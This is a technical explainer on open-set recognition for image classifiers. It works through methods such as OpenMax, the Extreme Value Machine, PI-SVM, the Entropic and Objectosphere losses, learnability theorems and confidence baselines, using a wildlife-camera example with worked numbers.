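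Suppose a photograph passes the gate for deer and gets probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, whose product is 0.72. With three known animals and the lynx as the only unknown, the threshold of half the openness is about 0.04, so the system labels the photograph "deer". A photograph far from all the training data fails every gate, even if the two-class machines would have given it high probabilities.

Mendes Júnior and colleagues point out that the W-SVM's bound comes from the one-class model, not from extreme value theory. The one-class model is sufficient because its gate is a factor in the product. The curves separate the known classes from one another and tighten the region inside the gate. The project page *Open Vision* describes the W-SVM as generally more accurate than the PI-SVM, which has no gate, but also more computationally demanding.

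Geng and colleagues object that both thresholds are the same for every class, even though classes may be distributed differently. A later method, POS-SVM, sets a separate threshold for each class from data.

### The PI-SVM: calibration without a gate

The PI-SVM of Jain and colleagues, which performed well on MNIST and LETTER, trains an SVM with an RBF kernel for each class against the rest. It takes the smallest scores among the class's training examples on the correct side of the boundary, which belong to the examples nearest the boundary, and fits a Weibull distribution to them. For a new input with score s, the probability of inclusion is F(s), where F is the fitted cumulative distribution function. The system multiplies this probability by the class's prior probability and returns the class with the highest result if that result exceeds a threshold.

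Jain and colleagues justify using only scores near the boundary by citing an earlier theorem, which shows that an SVM can estimate probabilities accurately only where support vectors are not sparse. SVMs are efficient because they keep few support vectors, and when there are few, the only region where they are not sparse is close to the boundary. The training examples there are effectively extreme values.

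They tested the PI-SVM on the Caltech 256 and ImageNet task that Scheirer and colleagues had used for the 1-vs-set machine. Over five trials with 88 classes each, its F-measure was 12 to 22 per cent better than that of the 1-vs-set machine. A variant that replaced the two-class SVM with a one-class SVM did noticeably worse than the PI-SVM, but better than an ordinary one-class SVM. The known negatives therefore contributed a good deal, even though the curve itself did not use them. The PI-SVM had the highest F-measure, but all the methods scored low on this task.

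The PI-SVM does not guarantee a bounded region. Far from all the data, the score of an RBF machine approaches its bias b, so the probability of inclusion approaches F(b). Mendes Júnior and colleagues note that the accepted region can be unbounded if b lies within the range of scores used for the fit. In the earlier example with two foxes on either side of a deer, the fox machine had a bias of 0.34. Suppose its curve has τ = 0.1, λ = 0.8 and κ = 1.5. Then F(0.34) is 0.15, and (leaving priors aside) with any threshold below 0.15, the PI-SVM accepts every distant input as a fox. If the curve started at τ = 0.5 instead, distant inputs would get a probability of zero. So whether the region is bounded depends on how the scores of a few borderline foxes compare with the bias.

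### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* applied the same statistics to a trained deep network. OpenMax leaves the network's weights alone and replaces only the softmax at the end. It measures distance in the space of logits, so each image is a point with one coordinate per known class. The preparation has three steps:

1. For each class, take the training images that the network classified correctly and average their logits. The result is the class's mean activation vector.
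2. Measure how far each of those images lies from the mean.
3. Fit a Weibull curve to the largest of these distances. The experiments on ImageNet used the largest 20.

The curve gives the probability F that an image at a certain distance from the mean is an outlier for the class. For a new image, OpenMax ranks the classes by logit and revises the top α of them. The class with rank i has its logit multiplied by

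wᵢ = 1 − ((α − i)/α) · Fᵢ

The highest-ranked class can lose the most, and the class with rank α loses nothing. OpenMax adds up everything the logits have lost and makes this sum the logit of an extra class, "unknown". It then applies softmax to all the logits, including the new one. The answer is "unknown" if that class has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below an uncertainty threshold. (The formula in the paper's algorithm has exp(−…) in the place of Fᵢ, which would penalise typical images and spare outliers. The accompanying text specifies the cumulative probability F, as here.)

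Suppose a lynx gets logits of 3 for fox, 8 for deer and 2 for badger, and the mean activation vectors are (10, 2, 0) for fox, (2, 10, 0) for deer and (0, 2, 10) for badger. The lynx is 3 units from the deer mean, 9.4 from the fox mean and 10.4 from the badger mean. If all three curves have τ = 1, λ = 1 and κ = 2, F is 0.98 for deer and almost 1 for fox and badger. The calculation below uses α = 3.

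| | Fox | Deer | Badger | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 3 | 8 | 2 | – |
| Softmax probability | 0.007 | 0.991 | 0.002 | – |
| Multiplier w | 0.67 | 0.35 | 1 | – |
| Revised logit | 2.00 | 2.76 | 2.00 | 6.24 |
| OpenMax probability | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.94 |

The ordinary network classifies the lynx as a deer with a confidence of 0.99, while OpenMax gives "unknown" a probability of 0.94. A real deer with logits of 2, 9 and 0 is only 1 unit from the deer mean, so F is zero and its top logit stays at 9. OpenMax therefore labels it "deer" with a probability of 0.999.

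The distance uses all the logits because the pattern across classes is informative. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for other sharks and for whales. Most fooling images raise the target class's logit without reproducing this pattern, so they are far from the class mean. In one of the paper's examples, a fooling image for "hammerhead" had a softmax probability of 0.98 and an OpenMax probability of 0.00 for that class, while a real hammerhead image had probabilities of 0.57 and 0.58.

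*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* states a theorem that OpenMax limits open-space risk in the space of logits. The proof relies on Bendale and Boult's results for combinations with non-negative weights, but logits can be negative, and then the theorem can fail. Suppose an input has logits of −20, 10 and −20, which puts it about 30 units from the deer mean. OpenMax subtracts 6.67 from the deer logit and −6.67 from the fox logit, then adds these two amounts to get a logit of 0 for "unknown". The revised deer logit is 3.33, so OpenMax labels the input "deer" with a probability of 0.97. Multiplying all the logits by ten moves the input much farther from the mean and raises this probability to nearly 1. The bound does hold for inputs whose leading logits are positive, provided at least four classes are revised, because "unknown" then gets the highest probability far from the means.

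### The ImageNet test of 2016

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* tested OpenMax on AlexNet, a network trained on the 1,000 classes of the 2012 ImageNet competition. The 80,000 test images included 50,000 from known classes, 15,000 from 360 classes that the organisers had dropped after the 2010 competition, and 15,000 fooling images.

OpenMax handled 9,847 more images correctly than the plain network (12.3 per cent of the total) and 3,450 more than softmax with its best threshold (4.3 per cent). The threshold alone therefore accounted for 6,397 more correct images than the plain network, about two thirds of OpenMax's gain. Because OpenMax also includes an uncertainty threshold, the remaining third is a better estimate than the full gain of what the distances and Weibull curves contributed.

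AlexNet names about 57 per cent of known images correctly and cannot reject unknown ones, so it was right on roughly 28,500 of the 80,000 inputs. OpenMax was right on about 38,400, or 48 per cent. It did especially well on fooling images, which made up half of the unknown inputs. Ordinary photographs of unknown classes were harder. In one example, the network mistook a picture of rocks for a baseball, with a softmax probability of 0.15 and an OpenMax probability of 0.17.

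As a baseline, the paper also trained a 1-vs-set machine on AlexNet's logits. Its F-measure was 0.407, against 0.595 for OpenMax. OpenMax's developers tuned its settings on held-out data. The procedure they describe includes a sample of unknown images but no fooling images, so to that extent the method relied on known unknowns.

OpenMax also rejected some images of known classes, often ones with several objects. One rejected photograph, labelled "agama" (a kind of lizard), also contained a jeep, and its logits were too far from the agama mean. OpenMax accepted separate crops of the lizard and the jeep.

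The way the network was trained may cause some false rejections. Geng and colleagues note that ordinary training does not push the images of a class towards their mean or use the distance that OpenMax measures. Later researchers trained networks to pull each class together and push different classes apart, which leaves more room between the known classes for unknown inputs.

### The Extreme Value Machine

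Rudd and colleagues' Extreme Value Machine fits a Weibull curve to every training example instead of every class. For an example xᵢ, the program finds the nearest examples of other classes and halves their distances, since a boundary halfway between two points leaves the widest margin. It fits a Weibull curve to these half-distances. The probability that a new input x belongs with xᵢ is then

exp(−(‖x − xᵢ‖/λᵢ)^κᵢ)

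Each example has a Weibull curve that converts an input's distance from that example directly into a probability. A class's score is the highest of these probabilities among its examples, and the system answers "unknown" if no class reaches the threshold. With a threshold of δ, each example accepts inputs up to a distance of λᵢ(ln 1/δ)^(1/κᵢ), where λᵢ and κᵢ are the scale and shape of its curve, so the accepted region is bounded.

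To save memory, the program then discards examples whose neighbours already cover them and keeps a small set of "extreme vectors". A new class can be added without retraining the whole system. However, training requires a separate fit for every example, which Mendes Júnior and colleagues consider computationally demanding.

The size of the region depends on where the other known classes are. In the example with foxes at 1 and 2, the half-distances for the deer at 9 are 3.5 and 4, so the deer region ends at around 13. If the foxes were at −91 and −92 instead, the half-distances would be about 50 and the region would extend to about 59, with the same deer. Geng and colleagues report a related criticism, that relying on the geometry of the known classes is risky if the unknown classes are arranged differently.

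### Choosing the tail

All these methods need a tail size, the number of extreme values to fit, and extreme value theory gives no rule for choosing it. Jain and colleagues found that fitting 5 per cent of the data instead of 20 per cent could change accuracy by 15 to 20 per cent, and that some models needed the smaller tail and others the larger one. Choosing the size by cross-validation proved unstable.

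The PI-SVM sets the tail size to 1.5 times the number of support vectors from the positive class, with a minimum of three, because support vectors lie on or near the boundary by construction. On the LETTER data, they made up between 19 and 59 per cent of the training data, depending on the class and the trial, so no fixed percentage would have matched them. Any multiple between 1.25 and 2.5 worked well in the PI-SVM tests. The rule is useful but empirical, and it does not carry over directly to neural networks, which have no support vectors.

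A fixed number such as OpenMax's 20 also covers a larger share of a small class than of a large one. It covers the most unusual 2 per cent of a class with 1,000 correctly classified images, but two thirds of a rare class with 30, including many typical ones. Geng and colleagues expect difficulties when rare known classes and unknown classes appear together in a test.

### Unknown inputs inside the bound

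The proof for CAP scores guarantees that accepted inputs lie within a distance R of the training data, whatever the unknown class, but it does not limit how many unknown inputs lie within R. In the example with a threshold of 0.1, an unknown animal at 7 would be labelled "deer" with a score of 0.37, while a real deer at 7.5 would score only 0.11.

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* acknowledges that OpenMax will not detect a photograph of a hammerhead altered slightly so that the network classifies it as a great white shark, because the mean activation vectors do not capture such fine differences. OpenMax can detect an image altered so that the network assigns it to a less similar class. When a hammerhead image was altered to be classified as a scuba diver, OpenMax gave "unknown" a probability of 0.49, higher than the 0.32 that softmax had given "scuba diver".

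The bound also applies only in the space where the method measures distance. OpenMax works with logits, and images that look nothing alike can have nearly the same logits. An attacker can exploit this by searching for an image whose internal features match those of a known class. Rozsa and others, cited by Geng and colleagues, found that OpenMax resisted traditional attacks better than softmax but was just as vulnerable to attacks that directly targeted the network's deep features.

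## What must be assumed or sampled about unknown inputs

A bounded accepted region excludes distant inputs, but unknown inputs can still fall inside it. How much of the region a classifier should accept depends on how many unknown inputs there are and where they lie, and this question has a definite answer once both are specified.

### The best rule for stated unknowns

In the example of the two bell curves, class A is centred at −1 and class B at +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose 10 per cent of all inputs are unknown, every error costs 1 and a correct rejection costs nothing. The best rule, which Franc and colleagues derived in general form, then accepts an input x only if

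0.1 · u(x) < 0.9 · k(x) · maxᵧ p(y | x)

The right side depends only on the distance to the nearer class centre. It is 0.18 at either centre and 0.109 at x = 0, halfway between them.

If the unknowns are spread evenly from −20 to 20, their density u(x) is 1/40 and the left side is 0.0025 throughout. The right side falls to that level about 2.9 beyond each centre, so the best rule rejects everything below about −3.9 or above about 3.9. If the unknowns instead follow a bell curve centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the left side peaks at 0.080, where the right side is 0.109. The left side is also smaller than the right everywhere else, so the best rule rejects nothing.

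The training data are identical in both cases. The table shows the share of all inputs that each rule gets wrong.

| Rule | Unknowns spread from −20 to 20 | Unknowns around 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reject beyond 3.9 | 16.4% | 24.4% |
| Reject nothing | 24.3% | 24.3% |

Wrongly assuming an even spread adds almost no errors here, but it can add many when unknowns are more common. If unknowns lie around 0 and make up more than about 13 per cent of inputs, the best rule rejects some inputs in the middle. If they make up half, it rejects everything between −0.84 and 0.84 and gets 26 per cent of inputs wrong. A designer who knows the share but assumes an even spread would instead reject everything beyond 3.0 and get 59 per cent wrong.

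Costs are often hard to state, so Franc and colleagues also consider limits. One version minimizes wrong labels among accepted known inputs, given a minimum share of known inputs to accept and a maximum share of unknown ones. Its solution doesn't depend on the share of unknowns in the test. Another version constrains precision, the share of accepted inputs that are known, and its solution does depend on the share of unknowns. In all the versions, the best score adds a multiple of the density ratio u(x)/k(x) to the expected loss from the best label, so even the first version depends on how unknown inputs are distributed.

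Some systems include both assumptions in their formulas. Erlygin and colleagues set a prior probability β that an input belongs to nobody in the gallery of known identities, and combine it with their uniform density for unknown identities on the sphere. They then use Bayes' theorem to calculate each input's probability of being unknown, and the accuracy of that probability depends on both choices.

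### When high confidence is a reason to reject

Narasimhan and colleagues worked out what the best rejection rule implies for confidence in a simple open-set problem, with one class missing from training and no penalty for misidentification. The best rule is to reject an input when its probability of belonging to the missing class exceeds a fixed threshold. A network trained on the known classes outputs each class's probability divided by the total for all known classes. The rule is therefore equivalent to rejecting an input when the network's confidence is *higher* than a threshold that varies from input to input.

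Two photographs show how this can happen. In both, the true probability of a fox is 0.30.

| | Fox | Deer | Badger | Lynx | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Second photograph | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

With t = 0.5, the cut-off on confidence is 0.30/(1 − 0.5) = 0.60 for both. The best rule accepts the first photograph, which almost certainly shows a known animal, and rejects the second. An ordinary confidence threshold of 0.5 does the reverse. (If wrong labels also had a cost, the doubt between three animals might be a reason to reject the first photograph as well.)

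This does not mean that confident inputs are usually unknown. The cut-off depends on the probability of the best class among all classes, including the one missing from training, and a network trained only on known classes cannot provide that probability. In the extreme case, where three known animals are always equally likely, confidence is 1/3 whether the probability of a lynx, the unknown class, is 0.01 or 0.99, so no confidence threshold can help. Narasimhan and colleagues add that the largest logit can also fail, because it too contains no information about the unknown distribution.

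### What an algorithm can learn from known examples

Nobody can specify the distribution of unknown unknowns. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues examined whether an algorithm can perform well whatever that distribution is, given enough examples of the known classes. They used the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which studies when an algorithm is guaranteed to get close to the best classifier in some family. Their setting includes open-set recognition, since the system must also name the known classes.

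They call a combination of a known distribution, an unknown distribution and a share of unknowns a domain. Let H be the family of classifiers to choose from and S a training set of n known examples. Detection is learnable for a given set of domains if there are an algorithm A and a sequence ε(n) that shrinks to zero, such that in every domain of the set

average of R(A(S)) − lowest R(h) in H ≤ ε(n)

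Here R is the expected loss on the domain's mixture of known and unknown inputs, and the average is over training sets. The same ε(n) must work for all the domains, although the training sets contain no unknown inputs.

This definition leads to a simple test. The algorithm cannot tell from known examples what share α of the inputs will be unknown, so it returns the same classifier for every share. The expected loss of a fixed classifier changes along a straight line as α grows. If the algorithm is to approach the lowest possible loss at every share, the lowest loss must follow a straight line too:

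lowest R_α = (1 − α) · lowest R_k + α · lowest R_u

R_k and R_u are the losses on known and unknown inputs. Fang and colleagues call this the linear condition. They prove that if both distributions are fixed and only the share of unknown inputs can vary, detection is learnable exactly when the condition holds.

The bell curves do not meet this condition. The lowest error on known inputs alone is 15.9 per cent, and the lowest on unknown inputs alone is zero, since a classifier can reject everything. When 10 per cent of inputs are unknown, the condition therefore requires a lowest error of 14.3 per cent. The actual lowest error is 16.4 per cent for unknowns spread evenly and 24.3 per cent for unknowns around 0. For unknowns around 0, no single classifier is best at both a 10 per cent share and a 50 per cent share, because the best rule rejects nothing at 10 per cent and rejects a wide strip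 in the middle at 50 per cent.

The impossibility theorem follows from such overlaps. If every domain is possible, detection is not learnable for any family H that contains at least two different ways of separating known from unknown inputs, as every practical family does.

Removing the overlap is not enough. A second theorem considers only domains in which known and unknown inputs never share a point. Detection is still not learnable if three things are true of H:

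- for every point, some classifier in H rejects it;
- the accepted regions can contain arbitrarily many points;
- the VC dimension of the division into known and unknown is finite.

The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can divide in every possible way, and in closed-set learning a finite value normally guarantees that learning works. Suppose H consists of all classifiers that accept one interval on a line. Deer occur only at 6 and 9, equally often, and an unknown animal occurs only at 7.5. Any interval that contains both 6 and 9 also contains 7.5. If half of all inputs are unknown, the lowest possible error is 25 per cent, achieved by accepting only one of the two deer points, but the linear condition requires zero error.

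Learning becomes possible under narrower conditions. Fang and colleagues show that, for fully connected neural networks and for known and unknown inputs that never overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the feature space is finite. Digital images technically qualify, because they consist of numbers that each have 256 possible values. But a colour photograph of 800 by 600 pixels has three such numbers per pixel, so there are 256 to the power of 1.44 million possible images. If an unknown input can be any image that the known classes never produce, an image missing from the training data could be known or unknown. The guarantee would then presumably require a training set that covers nearly every image the known classes can produce.

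The paper's more practical lesson is that detection is learnable for images whose classes and styles clearly differ from the known ones, but that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) extended the theory to commonly used evaluation metrics. They again found cases where detection cannot be learned, and conditions that may hold in practice under which it can.

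Several of the negative results depend on requiring a single ε(n) for all domains. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish this uniform learnability from a weaker, non-uniform kind. They show that those results become positive under the weaker requirement, and they give algorithms for the learnable cases. A designer who relies on a non-uniform result knows that some amount of data is enough, but may not know how much.

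### An assumption that makes learning possible

The 2021 paper of Fang and colleagues on open-set learning had used a more lenient definition from the start. There, H is "almost agnostic" PAC learnable if, for any tolerance ε₀ fixed in advance, some algorithm satisfies

R_α(result) ≤ lowest R_α in H + ε + ε₀

with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of known examples is large enough. The number needed may depend on the distribution as well as on ε and δ. More data can make ε as small as one likes, but ε₀ remains.

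Their artificial unknowns, spread evenly where known inputs do not occur, provide the missing assumption. Fang and colleagues bound what it costs if the real unknowns are different. For any classifier in H, the loss with real unknowns and the loss with artificial ones differ by at most

α · (discrepancy + Λ)

The discrepancy measures how much the classifier's disagreement with another member of H can differ between the two kinds of unknown. Λ is the lowest combined loss that any one member of H has on both kinds, and it is zero if H contains a classifier that rejects everything. If the real unknowns all fall in one small part of the area that the artificial ones cover, the discrepancy may be large and the bound too loose to be useful.

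To build the artificial unknowns, a program draws random points from a broad distribution and estimates how common known inputs are at each point, relative to that distribution. In theory, a point counts as unknown if the estimate is zero. Two bell curves are never exactly zero, so this rule would leave no room for unknowns. The practical version uses a small cut-off τ and adds an extra weight β to the points below it. Training then penalises the classifier for accepting those points. As in the example of the bell curves, the designer chooses where the assumed unknowns begin, here by setting τ, and their share, by setting β. For example, if half of the broad distribution lies where known inputs never occur, β = 1 corresponds to a share of one third.

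### The background class

A designer can also collect examples of unknown inputs instead of describing them, which makes those examples known unknowns. Narasimhan and colleagues propose one estimator that learns from a "wild" sample, which mixes known and unknown inputs, as the wildlife camera's first month of photographs might. An older practice is to gather photographs of other things and train the network with an extra output for them, called a background or garbage class.

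Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, trace the background class to a 1990 paper by Matan and others, which added a constant to the denominator of the softmax:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(a) + Σₖ exp(zₖ))

The constant acts as a "none of the above" class whose logit is always a. Unlike the ordinary softmax, this formula depends on the level of the logits. With a = 5, logits of 12, 10 and 10 give a top probability of 0.79, but logits of 2, 0 and 0 give only 0.05. With a background class, the network learns to set a separately for each input.

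With enough examples and a flexible enough network, a background class would reproduce the best rule for the unknowns in the sample, with their density in place of u(x) and their share in place of π. That rule may be poor for other unknowns. Suppose the known unknowns for the two bell curves all come from a narrow bell curve around 10 (standard deviation 0.5) and make up 10 per cent of the data. The best rule for that sample rejects only inputs between about 7 and 19, so it labels an input at −10 "A".

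Object detectors usually have a background class. Dhamija and colleagues warn that this class is a likely source of negative set bias, because real-world backgrounds vary almost without limit. A background class also forces all unknown inputs into one region of feature space, even if some resemble foxes and others bicycles.

### The Entropic Open-Set and Objectosphere losses

Their alternative is to have no extra output and to train the network to be undecided about known unknowns. With K known classes, the Entropic Open-Set loss is

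- −log p_c(x) if x belongs to the known class c;
- −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x) if x is a known unknown.

The first line is the ordinary loss. The second is lowest when all K probabilities are equal. If the camera's network gives a hiker probabilities of 0.21 for fox, 0.69 for deer and 0.10 for badger, the loss is 1.41. The loss reaches its minimum of 1.10 when each probability is 1/3, and a confidence threshold then rejects the hiker easily.

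The second loss uses the observation that unknown inputs tend to have short feature vectors. Let F(x) be the vector that the last layer receives and ‖F(x)‖ its length, or magnitude. The Objectosphere loss adds a term to the Entropic loss:

- λ · max(ξ − ‖F(x)‖, 0)² for known classes;
- λ · ‖F(x)‖² for known unknowns.

The designer chooses the weight λ and the minimum length ξ. With ξ = 10, a fox whose feature vector has length 6 adds 16λ to the loss, and a hiker whose vector has the same length adds 36λ. If the last layer has no bias terms, a vector of length zero gives logits of zero and therefore equal probabilities. Dhamija and colleagues prove that this zero vector is the only minimum of the Objectosphere loss for a known unknown, whereas the Entropic loss may have others. Their "scaled" version also multiplies confidence by ‖F(x)‖ before applying the threshold.

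In a small network trained on MNIST digits, with handwritten letters as known unknowns, the new losses changed the lengths of the feature vectors as intended. Ordinary training gave an average length of 95 for known test images and 32 for unknown ones. The Objectosphere loss gave averages of 77 and 2.

To compare the networks, Dhamija and colleagues introduced the OSCR curve, adapted from one used in open-set face recognition. They criticized the older curve of accuracy against confidence because it shifts with the ratio of unknown to known inputs in the test, and because squaring every confidence can improve it without changing the order of the inputs. The OSCR curve avoids both problems because each axis measures a share of one group, known or unknown, and only the order of the scores affects the curve. At the lowest threshold, where the classifier accepts every input, the correct classification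 rate equals the closed-set accuracy.

The table gives each network's correct classification rate at the threshold where it accepts 1 per cent of the unknown inputs. The known unknowns were letters for the digit network and half of the broad categories in CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 network. The other half of those categories appeared only in the test.

| Known classes | Unknown inputs in the test | Ordinary | Background class | Entropic | Objectosphere |
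|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Devanagari characters | 8% | 75% | 96% | 97% |
| MNIST digits | NotMNIST | 50% | 91% | 95% | 96% |
| MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | 93% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | other CIFAR-100 categories | 23% | 34% | 35% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 46% | 48% | 43% | 51% |

Letters worked very well as a sample for recognising other unknown characters. With photographs, all three methods improved scores on other categories of object, but the scores remained low. On house numbers, which look nothing like the known unknowns, the Entropic loss did slightly worse than ordinary training. The scaled version of the Objectosphere loss scored highest in both photograph tests, with 43 per cent on the other categories and 55 per cent on the house numbers.

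The choice of sample mattered as much as the loss. Training the digit network with letters helped it reject photographs, but training it with photographs did not help it reject letters. Photographs are so different from digits that the network can reject them without learning what sets a digit apart. Dhamija and colleagues note that this result fits the known importance of hard negatives, negative examples that closely resemble the class of interest.

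### Classes that were not sampled

A network that rejects the unknown classes sampled for its training may have learned to reject only those classes. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* tests this with three ways of grouping the 1,000 ImageNet classes, called P1, P2 and P3. WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy by meaning, determines how close the groups are to each other.

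| Protocol | Known classes | Known unknowns | Unknown unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 116 kinds of dog | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 non-animals |
| P2 | 30 kinds of hunting dog | 31 other kinds of hunting dog | 55 other four-legged animals |
| P3 | 151 mixed classes | 97 mixed classes | 164 mixed classes |

In P3, all three groups contain animals, plants and objects from the same broad categories. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on each protocol in three ways: on the known classes only, with a background class, and with the Entropic loss. They drew separate OSCR curves for new images of the known unknowns and for the unknown unknowns.

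On new images of the known unknowns, both methods beat ordinary training in all three protocols, and the Entropic loss generally did better. On the unknown unknowns, most of the gain disappeared. The Entropic loss still helped in P1, at thresholds that allow a fair number of false acceptances. In P2 and P3, neither method clearly improved on ordinary training, and all three networks gave many unknown images a very high probability of belonging to some known class. Accuracy on the known classes did not fall, and in some cases it rose slightly.

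The result is discouraging because P2 and P3 are closer to what a wildlife camera would face. But the researchers did little tuning. They suspected that the weights they used to balance the background class were too drastic, and they left the weights of the Entropic loss for later research.

### Magnitude collapse

van den Bergh and colleagues went back to these protocols in 2026 and found that the losses could also damage the recognition of known classes. They tested the Objectosphere loss and Outlier Exposure, which is the Entropic loss except that it gives the known unknowns half the weight. Both shorten the feature vectors of known unknowns, and also those of known classes that resemble them. Real foxes may then end up near the origin, mixed with the known unknowns, the unknown unknowns and other known classes. The researchers call this magnitude collapse.

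The next table gives the area under the OSCR curve, in per cent. CIFAR+50 is a small benchmark with four CIFAR-10 classes as the known classes, 50 CIFAR-100 classes as known unknowns, and 50 as unknown unknowns. The last column uses PostMax instead of confidence. PostMax is a score that takes the length of the feature vector into account.

| Training | CIFAR+50 | P1 | P2 | P3 | P3 with PostMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
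| Known classes only | 90.4 | 75.6 | 64.9 | 78.1 | 78.9 |
| Background class | 96.3 | 77.5 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 79.7 |
| Outlier Exposure | 96.2 | 77.4 | 66.9 | 77.7 | 77.0 |
| Objectosphere | 96.2 | 77.7 | 67.8 | 78.1 | 76.9 |

On CIFAR+50, the small benchmark, training with known unknowns added almost 6 points with every method. On P3, it added nothing with plain confidence, and with PostMax, training with either of the two losses that shorten feature vectors scored about 2 points below ordinary training. A comparison on CIFAR+50 alone would not have revealed this.

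Similar known unknowns cannot be the whole explanation, because the background class used exactly the same images. Its training target is different. For a network to give any class a probability above 1 − ε, including "other", it is enough that the top logit leads every rival by

log((1 − ε)/ε) + log(C − 1)

where C is the number of outputs. With three animals, an "other" class and ε = 0.01, the required lead is 5.7. The lead equals the length of the feature vector multiplied by a factor that depends on its direction and on the weights. Weight decay keeps the weights small, so a confident answer needs a long vector. If the factor is 0.5, a length of 11.4 is enough. Training with a background class therefore lengthens the vectors of known unknowns too, whereas the Entropic loss is already at its minimum when the length is zero.

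Two further observations support the mechanism, the second less clearly than the first. On P3, known classes with shorter average vectors had lower correct classification rates under the two losses, and length explained up to 38 per cent of the variation between classes. The researchers also trained networks on handwritten digits with the letters a to m as known unknowns, because i and l can look like a 1 and g like a 9. Depending on the postprocessor, the rate for the digit 1 was 94 to 98 per cent under ordinary training but 58 to 89 per cent with the Objectosphere loss. The vectors for the digit 9 also became shorter, but its rate was 94 to 95 per cent with the Objectosphere loss, above the 90 to 92 per cent of ordinary training. The rate for the digit 1 also fell with the background class, to 67 per cent with one postprocessor.

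Collapse complicates the case for collecting known unknowns that resemble the known classes. These examples are the most informative, but they are also the most harmful when the loss shortens their feature vectors. Van den Bergh and colleagues recommend a plain background class combined with a score such as PostMax or GHOST. With PostMax, the background class beat ordinary training by 1.0 point on P1, 3.0 on P2 and 0.8 on P3. These gains are much smaller than those on CIFAR+50, and the ImageNet figures are reported without any measure of variation between training runs. A Swin transformer, the second architecture tested, gave a similar ranking on P2.

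## How confidence thresholds perform in tests

Known data alone cannot determine the right confidence threshold, but a threshold may still reject most of the unknown inputs found in practice. The usual baseline, proposed by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel in 2017, uses an ordinary network's confidence, or softmax score, to tell known inputs from unknown ones. For several years, developers of specialised open-set methods reported beating this baseline by wide margins.

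### A better-trained baseline

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Recognition*, suspected that the baseline had lost to other methods partly because nobody had trained it well. Its published AUROC was 0.577 on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, but the networks had been trained for only 30 epochs, or passes through the data. The next table shows the results as they improved the training step by step. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it.

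| Change | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC | Area under OSCR curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, softmax score | 64.3% | 0.689 | 0.514 |
| Largest logit as the score | 64.3% | 0.696 | 0.507 |
| 200 epochs, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 0.748 | 0.643 |
| Stronger random alterations of the images | 79.8% | 0.766 | 0.673 |
| 600 epochs | 82.5% | 0.782 | 0.703 |
| Learning-rate warm-up and label smoothing | 84.2% | 0.830 | 0.743 |
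| Five networks combined | 85.3% | 0.840 | 0.761 |

None of these changes used any information about unknown classes. Most were standard ways to raise closed-set accuracy, and AUROC rose with accuracy (correlation 0.93). But higher accuracy does not explain all of the gain in AUROC. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards a target slightly below 1 for the correct class, added 4.6 points of AUROC and only 1.7 points of accuracy.

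The same pattern held on the other standard benchmarks, which use handwritten digits, house numbers and the object photographs of CIFAR. The baseline's previously reported AUROC, averaged over six tests, was 0.790. Better training raised it to 0.928, and using the largest logit as the score raised it further to 0.946. The two best specialised methods, OpenHybrid and ARPL+CS, had published averages of 0.934 and 0.930, and ARPL+CS reached 0.945 with the improved training. Almost all of the earlier advantage of ARPL+CS over the baseline came from how the networks were trained.

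Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between closed-set accuracy and AUROC across datasets and methods. Part of this correlation must come from differences between the datasets, since digits are easier than photographs for both tasks. Comparing many networks on one dataset is a fairer test. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes as known, the correlation across architectures was 0.63 for unknown classes chosen to be easy and 0.88 for hard ones. Among five ResNet networks, it was at least 0.99 for both.

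Their theoretical explanation is that a more accurate network should have better-calibrated confidence, because training with the usual loss on unlimited data would give a perfectly calibrated classifier. But this covers only inputs from known classes. In the example with two bell curves, even perfect calibration on those inputs did not ensure low confidence on unknown ones. The correlation is therefore a finding about the unknown classes in these benchmarks and may not hold for others.

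### What the logits keep

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, and a short calculation shows what is lost. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula for the top class and rearranging gives

largest logit = log(confidence) + log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The last term is the energy score with its sign reversed. Energy, another common score, is defined as E = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ), so known inputs should have low energy. The largest logit thus combines two kinds of evidence, how far the best class leads its rivals and how high the logits are overall. Confidence keeps only the first. Three invented photographs show the difference:

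| Photograph | Logits (fox, deer, badger) | Confidence | Largest logit | −E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a fox in daylight | 9, 3, 2 | 0.997 | 9 | 9.00 |
| a fox at dusk | 9, 8, 2 | 0.73 | 9 | 9.31 |
| a lynx | 4, −2, −3 | 0.997 | 4 | 4.00 |

A confidence threshold of 0.9 accepts the lynx and rejects the fox at dusk, while a threshold of 6 on the largest logit does the reverse. The largest logit is the better guide to whether the animal is known, but it doesn't reflect the risk that the classifier will call the fox at dusk a deer. This is probably why switching to logits raised the AUROC on TinyImageNet but slightly lowered the area under the OSCR curve, which also takes misidentifications into account.

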